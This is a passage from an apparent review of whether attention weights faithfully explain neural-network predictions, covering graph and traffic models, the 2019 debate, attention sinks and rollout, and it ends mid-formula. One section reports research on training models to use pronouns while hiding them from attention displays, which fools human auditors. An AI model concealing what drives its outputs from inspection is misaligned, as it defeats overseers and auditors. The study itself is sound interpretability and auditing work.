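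The sentinel finding comes closer to a test. Park and colleagues marked every sensor that gave the sentinel a weight above 0.35, roughly the top tenth, and found that most were on the outskirts of the city and had few neighbours. They reasoned that information from the surrounding roads would add little there. They then removed the sentinel, which raised the test error slightly, from 2.27 to 2.34, much as it had raised the validation error. They were right to work in this order, first drawing an explanation from a map and then supporting it with an experiment that didn't depend on the map.

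### Attention enforcement

Jin and colleagues used what they saw in AttnAnalyzer to change the model. If well predicted roads have a different kind of attention from badly predicted ones, then replacing the attention of the badly predicted roads with that of the well predicted ones might improve their forecasts. The researchers' method, attention enforcement, makes this replacement.

It modestly reduced the mean error on the 10% of roads with the worst forecasts, from 8.98 to 8.37 in Ulsan (6.8%) and from 7.68 to 7.48 in Los Angeles (2.6%). If the other 90% of roads stayed as they were, the network-wide average error would fall by about 0.06 in Ulsan and 0.02 in Los Angeles. The improvement could still be useful to an operator who cares about the roads with the worst forecasts.

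The result supports part of the argument for attention displays. Changing the attention changed the errors, so attention does affect these forecasts, which a heatmap alone cannot show. The result also shows one way that inspecting a model can lead to improving it, which supporters of these tools promise but seldom deliver.

The result does not show that the diagnosis was right. Enforcement replaces a whole attention pattern, so it does not specifically test whether road 113 needed more information from road 112. The results table also has no control in which badly predicted roads get an arbitrary replacement, such as equal weights on all neighbours, the attention of a randomly chosen road, or complete self-reference. The attention the model learned for its worst roads was presumably poor, so many substitutes might have done better. If a random road's attention reduced the error as much as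 a well predicted road's, then what Jane learned from the good roads would have contributed nothing.

It is also unclear what the display itself added. Attention enforcement needs only a list of errors and a way to copy attention from one road to another, so someone could run it without looking at a heatmap. At most, the dashboard prompted the idea. That may well be valuable, but the evidence for it is thin. Jane is not a real user, and no user study measured whether analysts find faults faster or more often with AttnAnalyzer than with ordinary charts of speeds and errors. Two experts gave feedback, and one of them had helped to set the system's requirements. Most tools of this kind also lack user evidence, though there is some for GNNLens, a system for diagnosing errors in graph models.

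### Attention over events in a business process

Companies log routine work, such as the steps staff take between opening and closing a support ticket. A model that predicts the next step can warn of delays, and managers may want to know which earlier steps led to the prediction. Wang and Damiani (2025), in *Time-Aware and Transition-Semantic Graph Neural Networks for Interpretable Predictive Business Process Monitoring*, treated each case as a graph, with events as nodes and an edge from each event to the next. They trained several GATs on five public logs and showed their attention in heatmaps and other charts.

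Each event in Wang and Damiani's graphs has exactly one neighbour, and the softmax of a single score is always 1, as they state for their basic models. The attention weight is therefore the same whatever score the network computes for the edge, so a heatmap of these weights would be all one colour.

The models behind their charts multiply the score by a factor that shrinks with age:

$$\alpha_{i,i+1}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a^{\top}[v_i\,\|\,v_{i+1}]\big)\cdot e^{-\lambda\delta_i}$$

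Here $v_i$ describes event *i*, $\delta_i$ is the time between the event and the end of the case (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), and $\lambda$ sets how fast the factor shrinks. These numbers need not add up to 1, so they are not attention weights in the usual sense.

The charts show that in cases of more than 55 events, the last two or three events have the highest values. The share of events with a value above 0.05, which Wang and Damiani call the attention span, falls from about 34% in short cases to below 20% in cases of more than 90 events. They conclude that the model adapts its window and filters out irrelevant history.

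Several things weaken that reading. The share of events can fall while their number grows, since 34% of a ten-event case is three or four events and 20% of a 90-event case is 18. Part of the preference for recent events also comes from the formula rather than the data. Its size depends on $\lambda$, which was 0.3 for the log in the main charts. At that setting the oldest event keeps $e^{-0.3}$, or 74%, of its score, so applying the age factor once would not produce such a sharp peak. Wang and Damiani draw the scores and the age factor separately for one case of 36 events, so the reader can see each, which the combined heatmap does not allow.

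A more basic problem is that information cannot travel far through the graph. As Wang and Damiani describe the network, an event's vector passes through two GAT layers, each of which moves information by one edge. An event ten steps from the end therefore cannot affect the final prediction through the graph, however dark its cell is.

The main charts also come from the only one of the five logs where adding the age factor improved the model's accuracy, from 68.5% to 69.9%. On the helpdesk log, the same change reduced accuracy from 95.7% to 75.3%. Wang and Damiani include charts for the other logs in an appendix, but these would be of little use to a company because they explain models it should not deploy.

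### Attention that changes faster than relationships

People often judge an attention map of a social network by comparing it with relationships they already know. Knyazev, Augusta and Taylor (2019), in *Learning Temporal Attention in Dynamic Graphs with Bilinear Interactions*, measured how well the two match. Their model learned which people to connect only from data on who communicated with whom. One dataset recorded calls, text messages and physical proximity among 83 people, and the other covered 284 users of the programming site GitHub.

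At the end of training, they compared the learned attention with several kinds of relationship that the model had never seen. The measure was AUC, here the probability that a pair with the relationship has higher attention than a pair without it, so guessing gives 50%. These are the results for the version that allowed only a few strong links:

| Relationship | Match with learned attention |
|---|---|
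| Follows on GitHub | 86% |
| Close friend | 84% |
| Socialize twice a week | 70% |
| Connected through blogs or Twitter | 69% |
| Discuss politics | 68% |
| Tagged in the same Facebook photos | 62% |

The match for close friends is impressive because many of the messages were between people who were not friends. But Knyazev and colleagues add that attention "can evolve much faster than associations", which made it difficult to study closely. Attention changed faster because the training data for the 83 people contained 43,469 communications, each of which triggered an update, and only 365 new close friendships. A picture of the attention might therefore resemble the friendship network at one moment and resemble it less an hour later, even if no friendships had changed.

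This is a problem for dashboards with a time slider. Nobody can check tens of thousands of pictures, and a user who stops at a moment when the picture looks sensible will be reassured. Averaging over time would give a steadier picture, but it would hide the changes that a model of a changing graph is supposed to capture.

Knyazev and colleagues also ran a kind of control missing from the traffic study, training versions of the model with random links that stayed fixed throughout. In the test, each model had to rank everyone by how likely they were to be the next contact, so a lower average rank for the correct person is better.

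Learned attention clearly helped for the 83 people, with an average rank of 12.7 compared with 17.1 for random links. On GitHub the ranks were 67.3 and 71.6, and results varied by nearly 4 from one training run to the next. Learned attention therefore made little difference to the predictions on GitHub, even though that was the dataset where it best matched a real relationship. Listing each user's most frequent past contacts, without a neural network, gave a rank of 58. An attention map of the GitHub model would look convincing to anyone who knew who followed whom, but it would explain little about how well the model predicts.

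Even a correct drawing of a changing graph can mislead if it merges different times. Xu and colleagues point out that information can travel only along paths that respect the order of events. Suppose Ben talks to Carol on Monday and to Alice on Tuesday. Ben can tell Alice what Carol said, but he can't have told Carol on Monday what Alice said on Tuesday. A picture that shows both conversations as plain lines suggests that information could have passed between Alice and Carol in either direction.

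Edges can also have their own weights, separate from attention. *TempoKGAT* (Sasal, Busby and Hadid, 2024) describes a model for forecasting quantities such as disease cases and wind power. The model keeps only the neighbours with the strongest edges, computes attention over them, and multiplies each attention weight by the edge's own weight. If one neighbour has an attention weight of 0.6 on an edge of weight 0.2, and another has 0.3 on an edge of weight 0.9, the multipliers are 0.12 and 0.27. A map of attention alone would therefore rank the first neighbour higher, although the second has the larger multiplier.

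### Tools and displays from 2025 and 2026

Some recent traffic work still publishes attention as fixed pictures. *GAMMA-Net*, which uses the same Los Angeles sensors as ST-GRAT, builds one undirected graph from the attention weights of its final spatial layer and another from those of its final temporal layer. An algorithm then divides each graph into communities, or groups of strongly connected sensors. On the map, the spatial communities form tight clusters along major freeways, which is a sensible pattern, although the algorithm did not use freeway locations as input.

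The accompanying heatmaps are weaker evidence. They order the sensors by community, and dark blocks appear along the diagonal. *GAMMA-Net* presents these blocks as confirmation that the model has learned a meaningful structure. But the algorithm looks for groups with strong internal connections, so sorting the matrix by those groups will tend to produce dark blocks. A reader would need to see the same procedure applied to shuffled weights to judge whether the blocks mean much.

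*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) displays attention when its model detects an anomaly. The display shows the anomalous nodes in colour and the rest in grey, with the strongest attention edges that start or end at an anomalous node. This gives an operator a short list of connections to investigate when it is needed, which is more practical than a dashboard that someone has to explore. However, the software removes all other edges, including any stronger ones elsewhere, so attention can appear to converge on a suspected fault simply because of the filter. The paper's subtitle also refers to explaining "causalities" with attention, but a display of learned weights cannot establish causality without a test.

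*InteractiveGNNExplainer* combines GAT attention with a graph editor, so users can change an edge and see the new prediction. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) is for developers of graph models of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans. It has separate modes for the graph and for the trained model's use of it, which attention maps often fail to distinguish. Two modes show the graph itself, including which routes information could take and whether some edges are wrong, and need no trained model. A third measures how the trained model uses those routes and shows developers which periods, regions and variables have the worst forecasts.

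That separation would have helped with several of the cases above. In the business-process model, the available routes are enough to rule out any influence from distant events, without checking the weights. For road 113, the routes would show whether information from road 112 could arrive through other roads, and measuring the trained model could then show whether it did.

Displays that combine changing networks, predictions and explanations are still uncommon in medicine too. *Visualizing and Interpreting Temporal Care Team Dynamics for Cancer Survival Risk Analysis* (2026) cites *RetainVis* as a model for its work on how a cancer patient's care team collaborates over time. It notes that the earlier healthcare systems it reviews do not show collaboration networks, estimated risk and the contributions of individual features together on one timeline. It explains predictions through features,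 such as measures of how the team works together, so doctors do not have to interpret attention weights.

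## The case against reading attention weights as reasons for a prediction

Sceptics accept that attention weights are part of a model's calculation, but they object when users take a large weight on a word or a road as the reason for the prediction. Their case rests partly on simple arithmetic and partly on experiments that started an argument in 2019.

### Large weights, small contributions

In the three-neighbour example at the start, neighbour A has the largest attention weight, 0.6, but adds only 0.06 to the result. B has half the weight and adds 0.30, while C has the smallest weight and subtracts 0.20. Someone who reads only the weights will rank the neighbours' contributions incorrectly and won't learn that C lowers the result.

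Removing one neighbour at a time shows how far the weights can mislead. Suppose the network rescales the remaining weights so that they still add up to 1:

| Neighbour removed | Remaining weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | A 0.60, B 0.30, C 0.10 | +0.16 |
| A | B 0.75, C 0.25 | +0.25 |
| B | A 0.86, C 0.14 | −0.20 |
| C | A 0.67, B 0.33 | +0.40 |

Only the removal of B changes the decision. Without A, the supposedly most important neighbour, the model favours the same answer more strongly.

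Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed that something similar happens in BERT. They wrote the output of an attention head as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of word *j* after the head's output matrix. Their norm-based analysis measures the length of each term in the sum, $\lVert\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$, instead of the weight alone.

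Researchers ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The largest attention weights went to punctuation and to two tokens that BERT adds to every input, one at the start and one that separates paragraphs. These tokens had short vectors, so they contributed little. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. This explains why BERT's predictions had stayed the same when another group changed the weights on the separator.

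Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and vector length), but rarity had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the influence of words like "the" in a way that a heatmap of weights cannot show.

A defender of attention maps can answer that this problem mostly affects special tokens and punctuation. For all other words, weight and vector length were nearly unrelated (−0.06), and lengths typically stayed within about 22% of their average. Weights in a single row often differ tenfold, so differences in vector length would not usually reverse a clear ranking of ordinary words. This answer is fair for the average head. But in the head with the most variation, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest, and users can't tell from a heatmap which kind of head they are looking at.

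Norm-based analysis is also limited, because a length has no sign. In the three-neighbour example, it gives 0.06, 0.30 and 0.20, which corrects the order but does not show that C counts against the result.

### Different weights, same prediction

The argument over attention as explanation began in February 2019 with Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

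The experiments mainly used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text both forwards and backwards, with one attention layer on top. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, diagnosing patients from hospital notes and answering questions.

In its first test, "Attention is not Explanation" ranks the words of each text in three ways: by attention weight, by gradient, which estimates how sensitive the prediction is to each word, and by how much the prediction changes when the word is left out. It compares the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On long film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.3 with the leave-one-out scores. On posts about hockey and baseball, both figures were around 0.1.

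Replacing the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately raised the correlation between attention weights and gradients to about 0.65 on both datasets. So the main problem seems to be the mixing described earlier for deep layers, because an LSTM combines information from different words before the model applies attention.

For the second test, they changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in output. They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They found such weights for a large share of texts.

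Their best-known example is a film review that the model rated almost certainly negative. The original attention was on "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same output, 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. A user would find the original heatmap convincing, even though the model gave the same output with attention on "was".

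The results varied. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes were decisive. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth about a model, and that many unimportant words could add noise to τ. A text may also contain several good reasons for the same answer.

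### "Attention is not not Explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in August 2019 with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights on two grounds.

Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them, which are learned jointly with the rest of the model, and searched for new weights separately for each text. They therefore did not show that any single trained model would produce those weights. Finding another explanation also does not make the original one false. The film reviews averaged 179 words and the prediction was a single number, so, unsurprisingly, many sets of weights lead to the same result.

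Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own.

"Attention is not not Explanation" fixed every attention weight at the same value and retrained the model. If accuracy hardly falls, the model did not need attention, and its weights cannot explain much. This happened on both news datasets, so the paper dropped them. One of them, a set of posts about hockey and baseball, had given Jain and Wallace some of their lowest correlations.

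They trained the model eight times with different random seeds to see how much attention varies from the seed alone. Attention was surprisingly stable on short film-review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights for those patients less remarkable. This may not reassure a dashboard user, though, since retraining the model could produce very different weights for the same patient.

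One test is to give an LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights pick out informative words, the simpler network should perform better with them.

**A trained adversary.** Instead of searching text by text, they trained one whole model to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention far from the original's. Its loss for each text was

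$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term is the gap between the two models' predictions, the second measures how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts.

The adversary partly succeeded. On the long film reviews, it was as accurate as the original, and its attention weights differed from the original's by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69. Pushing the weights further apart usually reduced agreement with the original's predictions more than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested. The simpler network also performed poorly when guided by the adversary's weights, except on the anaemia task. The scores below are F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score.

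| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

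The table is good evidence that learned attention is not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that attention explains the LSTM's predictions. A second network that does well with the LSTM's weights shows that the highlighted words help predict the right answer, which is partly a property of the texts. The LSTM could still have relied on something else. The diabetes comparison is also a little unfair, because the adversary that supplied the weights for it was less accurate (0.690) than the original model.

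Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what people mean by an explanation. Some researchers want only a plausible account, like the one a person gives when justifying a past action. By that standard, an attention map can be acceptable even if other accounts exist, and the way to judge it is to ask people. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful account of which words were responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that, by this standard, it matters if a model can produce the same prediction with very different weights. They had confirmed that this is possible on some tasks, and said it should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention.

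The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Someone who opens a dashboard to find out whether the word "waste" drove a prediction is asking about faithfulness, and Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded part of Jain and Wallace's case on that question. The 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* judged the debate unlikely to end soon. In *There is More to Attention* (2025), Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari still described it as ongoing, and argued that explanations that are not strictly faithful can be valuable to users.

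### Removing the highest weights

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests whether attention ranks the vectors that enter the attention layer by their importance to the output. This is a weaker requirement than explaining a prediction in terms of the original words. Serrano and Smith used the method from the neighbour table above, setting some weights to zero, rescaling the rest, and running the last step of the model again.

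The first results gave some support to reading attention weights as reasons. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item, and when it did not, the two items tended to have similar weights. But the difference in effect was often small even when the highest weight was much larger. With a model that attends to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per document, more than 80% of documents in each of four datasets kept the same predicted category after either removal.

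The researchers ranked the attention weights from highest to lowest and removed them in that order until the prediction changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared this ranking with one based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each weight. In each of the 16 models tested in which the words' vectors mix before attention, the number of documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention ranking did. Some models that attend to individual words kept their prediction until most of the weights, including all the high ones, had been removed.

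Redundancy explains some of this. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it, so removing one doesn't change the prediction. But redundancy doesn't explain why gradients did better on the same documents.

Mixing information between words again made a large difference. In models without mixing, attention generally ranked inputs as well as gradients did, or better. This supports using attention to explain simple models such as *RETAIN* more than it supports transformer dashboards, because transformers mix information between words in every layer. Neither Serrano and Smith nor Jain and Wallace tested a transformer.

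If gradients do better, developers might reasonably stop using attention for this purpose, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposes. It argues that saliency methods already exist to give a faithful score for each input word, so researchers who want such scores need a reason to prefer attention. It is hard to think of a good one if word importance is the only goal. But people often use attention displays for other goals. A saliency score cannot show that one head links each word to the next, or that another has learned almost the same matrix twice.

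### Models that hide what they use

All these experiments altered the attention of an ordinary model or trained a rival to match it. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{R}=-\lambda\log(1-\alpha^{\top}m)$$

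Here $\alpha^{\top}m$ is the total attention on a list of forbidden words, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty is 4.6 when the model puts 99% of its attention on those words, 0.69 at 50%, and 0.001 at 0.1%.

In one task, the model had to identify the gender of the person described in a short biography. Pruthi and colleagues labeled the biographies using only their pronouns. BERT normally gave the pronouns 80.8% of its attention on average and was 100% accurate. When training penalized attention to the pronouns, that share fell below 0.001%, but accuracy was still 99.9%. A BERT trained on biographies with the pronouns removed reached only 72.8%, so the penalized model must still have used the pronouns.

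The models still used the pronouns, despite giving them little attention, in at least two ways. An LSTM passed information from a pronoun to the words around it before the attention layer, and it remained more than 99% accurate when Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' attention weights to exactly zero. The simplest model could not pass information between words, but it learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which made up for their tiny weights. Norm-based analysis could reveal these longer vectors but would miss the information passed between words in the LSTM.

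They also tested whether people would notice the manipulation. Three graduate students looked at predictions of whether a person was a physician or a surgeon, with words highlighted according to attention. They saw 50 predictions for each kind of attention and said whether gender had influenced each one. They answered yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with manipulated attention, although the manipulated model was just as accurate and its accuracy also depended on gender words. The students rated how well the highlights captured the real factors at 2.67 out of 4 for manipulated attention and 3.00 for ordinary attention.

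The sample was only three people, although they agreed almost perfectly. The 66% also doesn't measure how often they were right. Removing gender words from the data lowered the LSTM's accuracy only from 96.4% to 93.3%, so many individual predictions may not have depended on gender. Still, the students went from suspecting gender in most predictions to suspecting it in none, even though only the attention display had improved.

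Nobody adds such a penalty by accident. Hiding can also reduce accuracy, which fell from 76.9% to 61.0% for the same kind of LSTM on a film-review task. Engineers debugging their own model can therefore mostly set this result aside. It still matters to an outside auditor, such as a regulator, who may receive a tidy attention map without knowing how the company trained the model.

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) used only tasks where attention weights correlate well with other measures of importance. They studied whether attention maps increased people's trust in a model and reliance on it, and concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation even in these favorable cases. Because the study measured people's reactions, it does not settle whether the maps were faithful.

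### Attention sinks

In many transformers, the largest attention weights go to tokens with almost no meaning. A token is a word or piece of a word or, in image models, a small patch of the picture. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token of the text receives the most attention in 98% of heads. The survey defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. Typical sinks are the first token, punctuation and plain background patches.

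A common explanation is that softmax weights must add up to 1, even when nothing in the input is relevant. Suppose a head faces 100 tokens that all score 0. Each gets a weight of 0.01, and the head adds an average of 100 irrelevant value vectors to the result. If one token scores 7 instead, it gets 92% of the weight, and if its value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. The traffic model ST-GRAT has a built-in sentinel for this reason, whereas most transformers develop their own during training.

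The darkest column in the heatmap may mean that the head contributed almost nothing, although a user would naturally read it as marking the most important input.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied attention sinks in ten models that answer questions about images. These were recent open models as of October 2026, so the problem also affects newer systems than those in the 2019 debate. They counted an image patch as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times its equal share, meaning what it would get if the attention on the image were divided evenly among the patches. Seven of the ten models had strong sinks, which held between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image. In Pixtral-12B, a single patch typically received about 2,000 times its equal share.

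Two of the models share the same image-processing component but have different language models. Sinks received 2% of the attention on the image in one model and 24% in the other, so the language model, rather than the picture, largely determines whether sinks appear.

Zhang and colleagues found that a patch becomes a sink because its key vector points in the same direction as the key of the main sink in the text. When they removed that direction from the sinks' keys, the sinks' share of the attention fell to zero. They also gave the text sink's key to eight random patches, which then received more than 90% of the attention.

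They then removed the sinks throughout the model, by reducing this part of their keys to the typical level for the image, and measured what changed. In four models with strong sinks and ordinary attention:

- The freed attention went back to the sink in the text and did not spread over the image.
- Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, and the models gave the same answer as before in 94% to 99% of cases.
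- The most attended patch, which had never been on the object in question, was now on it in 16% to 72% of images.

The answers barely changed because the sinks had small value vectors. In the layer where the sinks were strongest, they received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but, as in the three-neighbour example, supplied little of the attention step's output, only 3% to 16% measured by vector length.

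The Gemma-4 models are an exception in that users cannot simply ignore their sinks. Most of their layers can attend only to nearby tokens, so question tokens are often too far from the text's sink to attend to it, and a few image patches take its place. These patches have value vectors of ordinary size, and the models use them. Removing them changed 15% of the answers in one Gemma-4 model and 22% in another, and did not make the attention map any cleaner. Two patches that look equally dark can therefore be irrelevant in one model and important in another.

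The same study also gives a reason to correct attention maps rather than abandon them. Zhang and colleagues used the attention map of Qwen3-VL-8B to choose which part of a picture to enlarge. The enlarged region missed the relevant object 78% of the time with the raw map and 10% of the time with the sinks removed. This suggests that the raw map contained useful information about the object's location, which the sinks had obscured.

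Attention maps can also highlight the wrong place for reasons other than sinks. Chen, Tan and Shen (2026), in *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs*, give an example where the attention for "duck neck" falls on the duck's wing. They suspect that the words the model has already generated influence where it attends next. They also found that tokens marking the start and end of an image add attention to unrelated areas. A user would probably conclude from the highlighted wing that the model had confused two body parts, though the error may be in the map.

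### Graphs: the same favourite everywhere

A problem specific to graph models arises in GATs, where the target node cannot affect the order in which an attention head ranks its neighbours. This is because the score is $\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(t_i+s_j)$, where $t_i$ depends only on the target and $s_j$ only on the neighbour.

Suppose two targets are each connected to the same three neighbours, whose $s$ values are 2, 1 and 0. One target has $t=1$ and the other has $t=-3$, and LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2.

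| Target | Scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| $t=1$ | 3, 2, 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| $t=-3$ | −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 |

The neighbours rank in the same order for both targets, but one neighbour seems to get clearly more weight than the rest for the first target, while the weights for the second seem almost equal. A user could easily invent an explanation for this difference, but it comes from a single number per target that is unrelated to how well any particular neighbour matches that target.

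On a map of a whole graph, a node with a high $s$ value has a thick edge to every target it is connected to. It looks like a hub, so the user may conclude that it matters to each target for a reason specific to that target. The ranking is not evidence of this, because the head would rank the node first even for a target to which it was irrelevant. Brody and colleagues point out that no target can ignore such a node.

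"How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?" used a lookup task to show the limits of a GAT, in which the target node cannot affect how its neighbours are ranked. Each target had to find the one neighbour with the same label, so every target needed a different neighbour ranked first. A GAT with one head could not learn even the training examples. With eight heads it learned them but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2, which lets the target affect the ranking, solved the task perfectly with one head and 100 different labels.

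Using several heads reduces the problem in an ordinary GAT, because each head can rank a different neighbour highest, and a display that keeps the heads separate would show this. The fixed order may also be right for the data, for example if traffic changes on one road come before changes on all its neighbours. The limit is specific to the GAT formula, but ST-GRAT uses the transformer's formula, so its attention to a road can depend on both the target and the neighbour. A user needs to know which formula the model uses before comparing two targets.

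### Graphs: weights that are almost equal

The second target in the table shows one way for a GAT to spread its attention almost evenly: when all the scores are negative, LeakyReLU shrinks the gaps between them. A large neighbourhood has a similar effect in any softmax. If one neighbour scores 1 point higher than all the others, its weight is

$$\frac{e}{e+n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of neighbours. With three neighbours that is 0.58. With 100 it is 0.027, while each of the others gets 0.010. The favourite still has almost three times the weight of any other neighbour, but on a scale from 0 to 1 all 100 edges look equally faint.

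Neighbours with equal weights can matter unequally because their value vectors can differ, so a user may misread such a picture. If A, B and C in the first example each had a weight of one third, they would contribute +0.03, +0.33 and −0.67. Their edges would look identical, but C's contribution would be twenty times the size of A's and would decide the result.

Near-equal weights suggest that the network is behaving much like a simpler graph model that averages each node's neighbours without attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test can check this. If a GAT with all its attention weights fixed at the same value predicts just as well, attention contributed little to its accuracy, and users can learn little from patterns in the thickness of the edges.

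## The case for recalculating attention before displaying it

Much of the evidence against raw attention rests on the fact that layers mix information from different words or nodes. Some researchers accept this but still think attention is informative. They hold that each weight describes one step of a longer calculation, so anyone who wants to know what reached the output has to combine the steps before displaying them.

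### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, combined the layers of a transformer by multiplication. Suppose word A takes half of its new vector from word B in the second layer, and B took 0.4 of its vector from word C in the first. Along that path, C supplies 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of A. C may also reach A through other words, so their method, attention rollout, adds up all the paths. Multiplying the layers' tables of weights does this in one go:

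$$\hat A^{(l)}=0.5\,A^{(l)}+0.5\,I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$$

Here $A^{(l)}$ holds the attention weights of layer *l*, averaged over heads. The identity matrix $I$, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, represents the residual connection. The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of word *i*'s final vector that rollout traces back to input word *j*. The equal weighting of attention and the residual connection is an assumption, since a real residual connection can matter more in one layer than in another.

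To test the method, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular to agree with "key". They blanked out one word at a time and ranked the words by how much this changed the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with that ranking, and rollout had 0.71. But raw attention in the first layer, before any mixing, already reached 0.69, so a user who knew to look there would have gained little from the calculation. On a DistilBERT model that judges sentiment, neither raw attention nor rollout was much use, with last-layer correlations with gradients of 0.09 and 0.13.

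Rollout corrects for mixing, but it leaves out value vectors, feed-forward networks and normalization, as Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) point out in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. An attention sink can therefore get a high rollout score even if its value vector is close to zero, which norm-based analysis would detect.

Rollout maps also lose detail as models get deeper. Biccari and colleagues trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements. They averaged $R$ over the test data and measured how much its rows differ, on a scale where 0 means identical rows and 1 means two rows have nothing in common. The figure fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11, although the models were about equally accurate. A rollout heatmap for the 11-layer model is a set of vertical stripes. It may still show which inputs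 receive the most attention overall, but not what any particular element drew on.

Rollout has two further limits that depend on the model's task. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that in image classifiers, rollout gives the same map whichever class the user asks about. In models that generate text from left to right, rollout favours early words because more positions can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without this left-to-right restriction and advised correcting for it before applying rollout to models that have it.

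Ayyar and colleagues tried to improve rollout for images. They treated the heads separately, kept only unusually high values, and in one version multiplied the attention by its gradient for a chosen class. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the class-specific maps agreed better than rollout with records of where people had looked (an AUC of 0.81 against 0.70). On a faithfulness test that restores the highest-ranked parts of a picture first, they scored 0.88 against rollout's 0.85, but scores typically varied by about 0.09 between images, so the gain in faithfulness is less clear than the gain in plausibility.

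### The computation tree

Graph networks need their own version of this calculation because information can only travel along existing edges. Researchers who used GAT weights as explanations had mostly used the layer average, the mean of an edge's weights over layers and heads. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed an alternative called GATT, which produces an edge attribution, a score for how much one edge contributed to one prediction.

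GATT starts from the target node's computation tree, which has the target at the top. Below the target are all the nodes it takes information from in the last layer, including itself. Each of those nodes has below it the nodes it took information from in the layer before. A network with two layers has a tree with two levels of edges.

The same edge can occur in the tree several times. In Shin and colleagues' example, the target is node 27 in a two-layer GAT, node 40 is its neighbour, and node 70 is a neighbour of node 40. Information from node 40 can cross the edge to node 27 in the last layer, or it can cross in the first layer and stay at node 27, which attends to itself in the last layer. The edge from 40 to 27 therefore occurs twice. The edge from 70 to 40 occurs only once, at the bottom of the tree, because information that crosses it in the last layer arrives at node 40 too late to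 reach node 27.

For each occurrence, GATT takes the edge's attention weight and multiplies it by every weight between that point and the target. It then adds up the results:

| Route from node 40 to node 27 | Weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Cross in the last layer | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cross in the first layer, then stay at node 27 | 0.9 × 0.25 | 0.225 |
| GATT score | | 0.475 |

In matrix form, the score of the edge from node *i* to node *j*, for target *v* in a network with *L* layers, is

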